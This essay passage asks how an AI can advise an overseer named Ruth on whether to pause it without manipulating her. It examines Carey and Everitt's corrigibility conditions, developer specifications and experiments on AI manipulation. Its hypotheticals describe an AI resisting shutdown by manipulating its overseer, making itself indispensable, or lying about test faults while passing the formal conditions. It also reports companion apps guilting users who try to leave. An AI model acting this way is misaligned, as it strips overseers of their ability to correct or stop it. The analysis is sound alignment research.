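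Armstrong thinks finding the acceptable range is still most of the work. This seems too pessimistic for Ruth's decision, since someone who knew very little about her could guess that she cares more about a dangerous dose than a late one. His worry is more convincing when the range is wide. The billionaire could reasonably give to dozens of charities, and an AI that stayed within the range could still pick whichever one it liked and lead him to it.

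An AI would need to know even less to apply a rule that covered only beliefs. It would have to avoid giving Ruth beliefs that were false or that the full record did not support. Armstrong is fairly hopeful about this part of the problem and thinks training on examples or formal methods might solve it. But an AI could follow this rule and still remind Ruth of the deadline every ten minutes and tell her one sad, true story after another.

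Developers could also ban the AI from using emotional appeals and repeated reminders whenever someone is deciding whether to pause or correct it. This would rule out some good advice. Ruth may have been treating the patients as numbers in a spreadsheet, and a vivid description might help her take them seriously. But she could get that help from a pharmacist, and it seems reasonable to give up some good advice from the one adviser whose own future is at stake.

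Klenk's rule against carelessness would require the AI to choose its methods because they show Ruth the reasons that bear on her decision. It could try to do this without knowing how the reasons balance. If it told stories about patients only when a story made her less likely to pause, that would be good evidence of carelessness. The rule could also apply to developers. If they trained the system on whether overseers let it keep running, they selected its messages for their effect rather than for what the messages revealed. But an AI with bad values could take great care to reveal what it wrongly considers reasons.

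The AI could also ask Ruth how bad she thinks a delay would be, whether she wants to hear about individual patients, and how often she wants reminders. Armstrong's valet does the same when he asks the billionaire what he wants to judge by. But asking doesn't always work. The billionaire who won't admit to liking flattery gives a wrong answer, and the valet might have to manipulate him to get the right one. The wording can matter too, since a question like "Would you want to know if a patient might die because of a pause?" isn't neutral.

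Ruth would do better to settle these things before any decision is pending. She could require the AI to list every failed test first, to send one reminder an hour before any deadline, and to describe individual patients only when she asks. Engineers wouldn't need a theory of fitting worry to check whether it had complied. Her instructions would still reflect what she valued when she wrote them, so someone has to know what she values, though the AI need not. But she can't foresee everything, and she may not have thought to forbid the AI from telling the pharmacies about a possible pause.

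### Knowing what people value and promoting it

Armstrong concludes that an AI that knew people's values might as well promote them directly. But people often know what someone values without having any right to act on it. A doctor who is sure that a patient would be glad to have had an operation still has to ask him. Ruth's AI could similarly know exactly how she weighs delays against dosing errors, use this to decide which tests to mention, and leave the decision to her.

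There are good reasons for the AI to use its estimate of her values only to choose what to tell her, and to leave the decision to her. The estimate may be wrong, and if she is still the one deciding, she can notice and correct it. She may also care about making the decision herself, and if so, an AI that made it for her would fail to promote everything she values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users within set limits. The company's reason is that it would otherwise be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

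An AI that promotes people's values well can still leave them with no control over it. Carey and Everitt (2023) give a formal example in *Human Control*. Their chatbot first manipulates its user, then works out what the user really values and does the opposite of what the user tells it. Its choices about when to shut down are all correct by the user's values. But if the user came to want only obedience, the chatbot would still do the opposite of what it was told, and the user would be worse off than if it had shut down.

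### A formal definition of control

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility for cases like Ruth's. The AI acts, the human decides whether to ask for a shutdown, and the AI then responds. Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for a shutdown, S = 0 that the AI shuts down, and U how well things turn out by the human's true values. The AI must meet three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If Ruth asks for a pause, she gets one.
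- **Vigilance:** whenever the expected value of U, given what Ruth has observed, is lower than it would be with a shutdown, H = 0. She asks for a pause whenever she needs one.
- **Caution:** the expected value of U if the AI shuts down is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. Pausing it does not leave her worse off than that.

They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions will not make things worse than neutral on average. The caution condition also deals with an AI that gets its way by making itself indispensable. If Ruth's system had ensured that no pharmacist could take over, pausing it would be a disaster, and a vigilant overseer would have no reason to ask for a pause. The system would be applying pressure through the target's situation, which the Mistake Account has trouble covering.

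Under Carey and Everitt's definition, influence is inappropriate only if it stops the human from asking for a shutdown when one is needed. This standard is objective because it depends on what is actually good for the human, not on what the AI or the human thinks. The AI's intentions don't matter either, whereas Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition required that a corrigible AI not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt prefer to look at behaviour because people can test it without examining the AI's internal workings.

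They acknowledge that this leaves room for other manipulation. The AI could change the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about other things, as long as it did enough good to make up for it. In their example, the AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

They also write that an AI meeting the conditions can't use deception, or withhold information, to avoid a shutdown. Taken literally, the definition seems to allow this. Suppose two weeks of normal service are worth 10, two weeks with a fault are worth −100, and a pause is worth 0. The chance of a fault is 5 per cent, and the AI has a perfect test for faults. Its policy is to tell Ruth that it passed, whatever the result.

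Expected value of letting it run: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Ruth hears the same message whether or not there is a fault, so given what she has seen, letting the system run is still worth 4.5 on average. She counts as vigilant even if she never asks for a pause, because vigilance only requires that her choice suit the evidence she has. The AI would obey if she asked, and a pause would do no harm, so the AI meets all three conditions while lying to her about a fault. If it had reported honestly, she would have paused it in the bad cases, and the expected value would have been 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. To exclude the lie, the definition would have to refer to the evidence the AI withheld, just as an evidence ideal must refer to withheld evidence to rule out censorship.

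To apply the conditions of vigilance and caution directly, the AI would need to know U, the human's true values, which is why Carey and Everitt call these two concepts "value-laden". They recognize that this is a problem, because corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the AI is wrong about those values. If engineers could give an AI people's true values, instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require full knowledge of what people value, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, using tools that detect lying, and preferring actions with small or reversible effects. Byrnes's survey, written three years later, suggests that researchers have since added proposals but still have no accepted definition of the line between counsel and manipulation.

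### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec also warns against relying on that understanding too much. It says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

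The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. For instance, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. This approach uses something like Railton's better-informed self to choose what to mention, and leaves the decision to the actual person.

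The Spec doesn't fit neatly under any one standard. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which is close to the influencer's standard for beliefs. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This part is objective, because whether a conversation has done that is a question of fact. The basic commitments in OpenAI's 2025 version also include not allowing people to use its models for manipulation or undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these commitments have not changed.

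The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on human oversight that applies to a case like Ruth's. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the section says models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. An AI that followed this would tell Ruth about the failed tests without first working out how she weighs delays against dosing errors. The section helps less with the widower, because the harm of a pause is also a risk. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

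Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says more about how to influence people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This objective standard is demanding because the AI has to know what is relevant to Ruth before it mentions the widower. The constitution also gives a warning sign that is easier to apply. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. But this test depends on the AI's own attitude, so an AI that was proud of its bad values might notice nothing wrong.

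### Experiments on manipulation by AI

Researchers who measure manipulation also have to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim of influencing the person, and the third had the same kind of aim and a set of psychological tactics.

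| Agent | Moved towards a harmful option, financial decisions | Moved towards a harmful option, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The researchers applied an objective standard for choices by deciding themselves which options were harmful. This is reasonable when one product is plainly worse than another, but harder to defend for a quarrel with a friend, where the best response depends on what the person wants from the friendship. More than a third of the people who talked to the helpful agent about money also moved towards a harmful option, so a bad choice alone does not show that an AI manipulated someone. The comparison between the groups is better evidence. The tactics made no clear difference, which fits the view that a list of forbidden techniques would miss a lot of manipulation.

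In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues avoided deciding what was good for people. They examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly two out of five, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

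The study identified manipulation by the tactic used and took the user's own decision to leave as its point of comparison. This is close to the test for akrasia, and an AI could apply it knowing only what the person had said. The test can't distinguish users who stayed against their better judgement from those who changed their minds because the hint made them curious. But if Ruth had said she was going to pause the system, it would not need a theory of human values to see that it should let her go rather than reply that it had one more thing to tell her about the widower.
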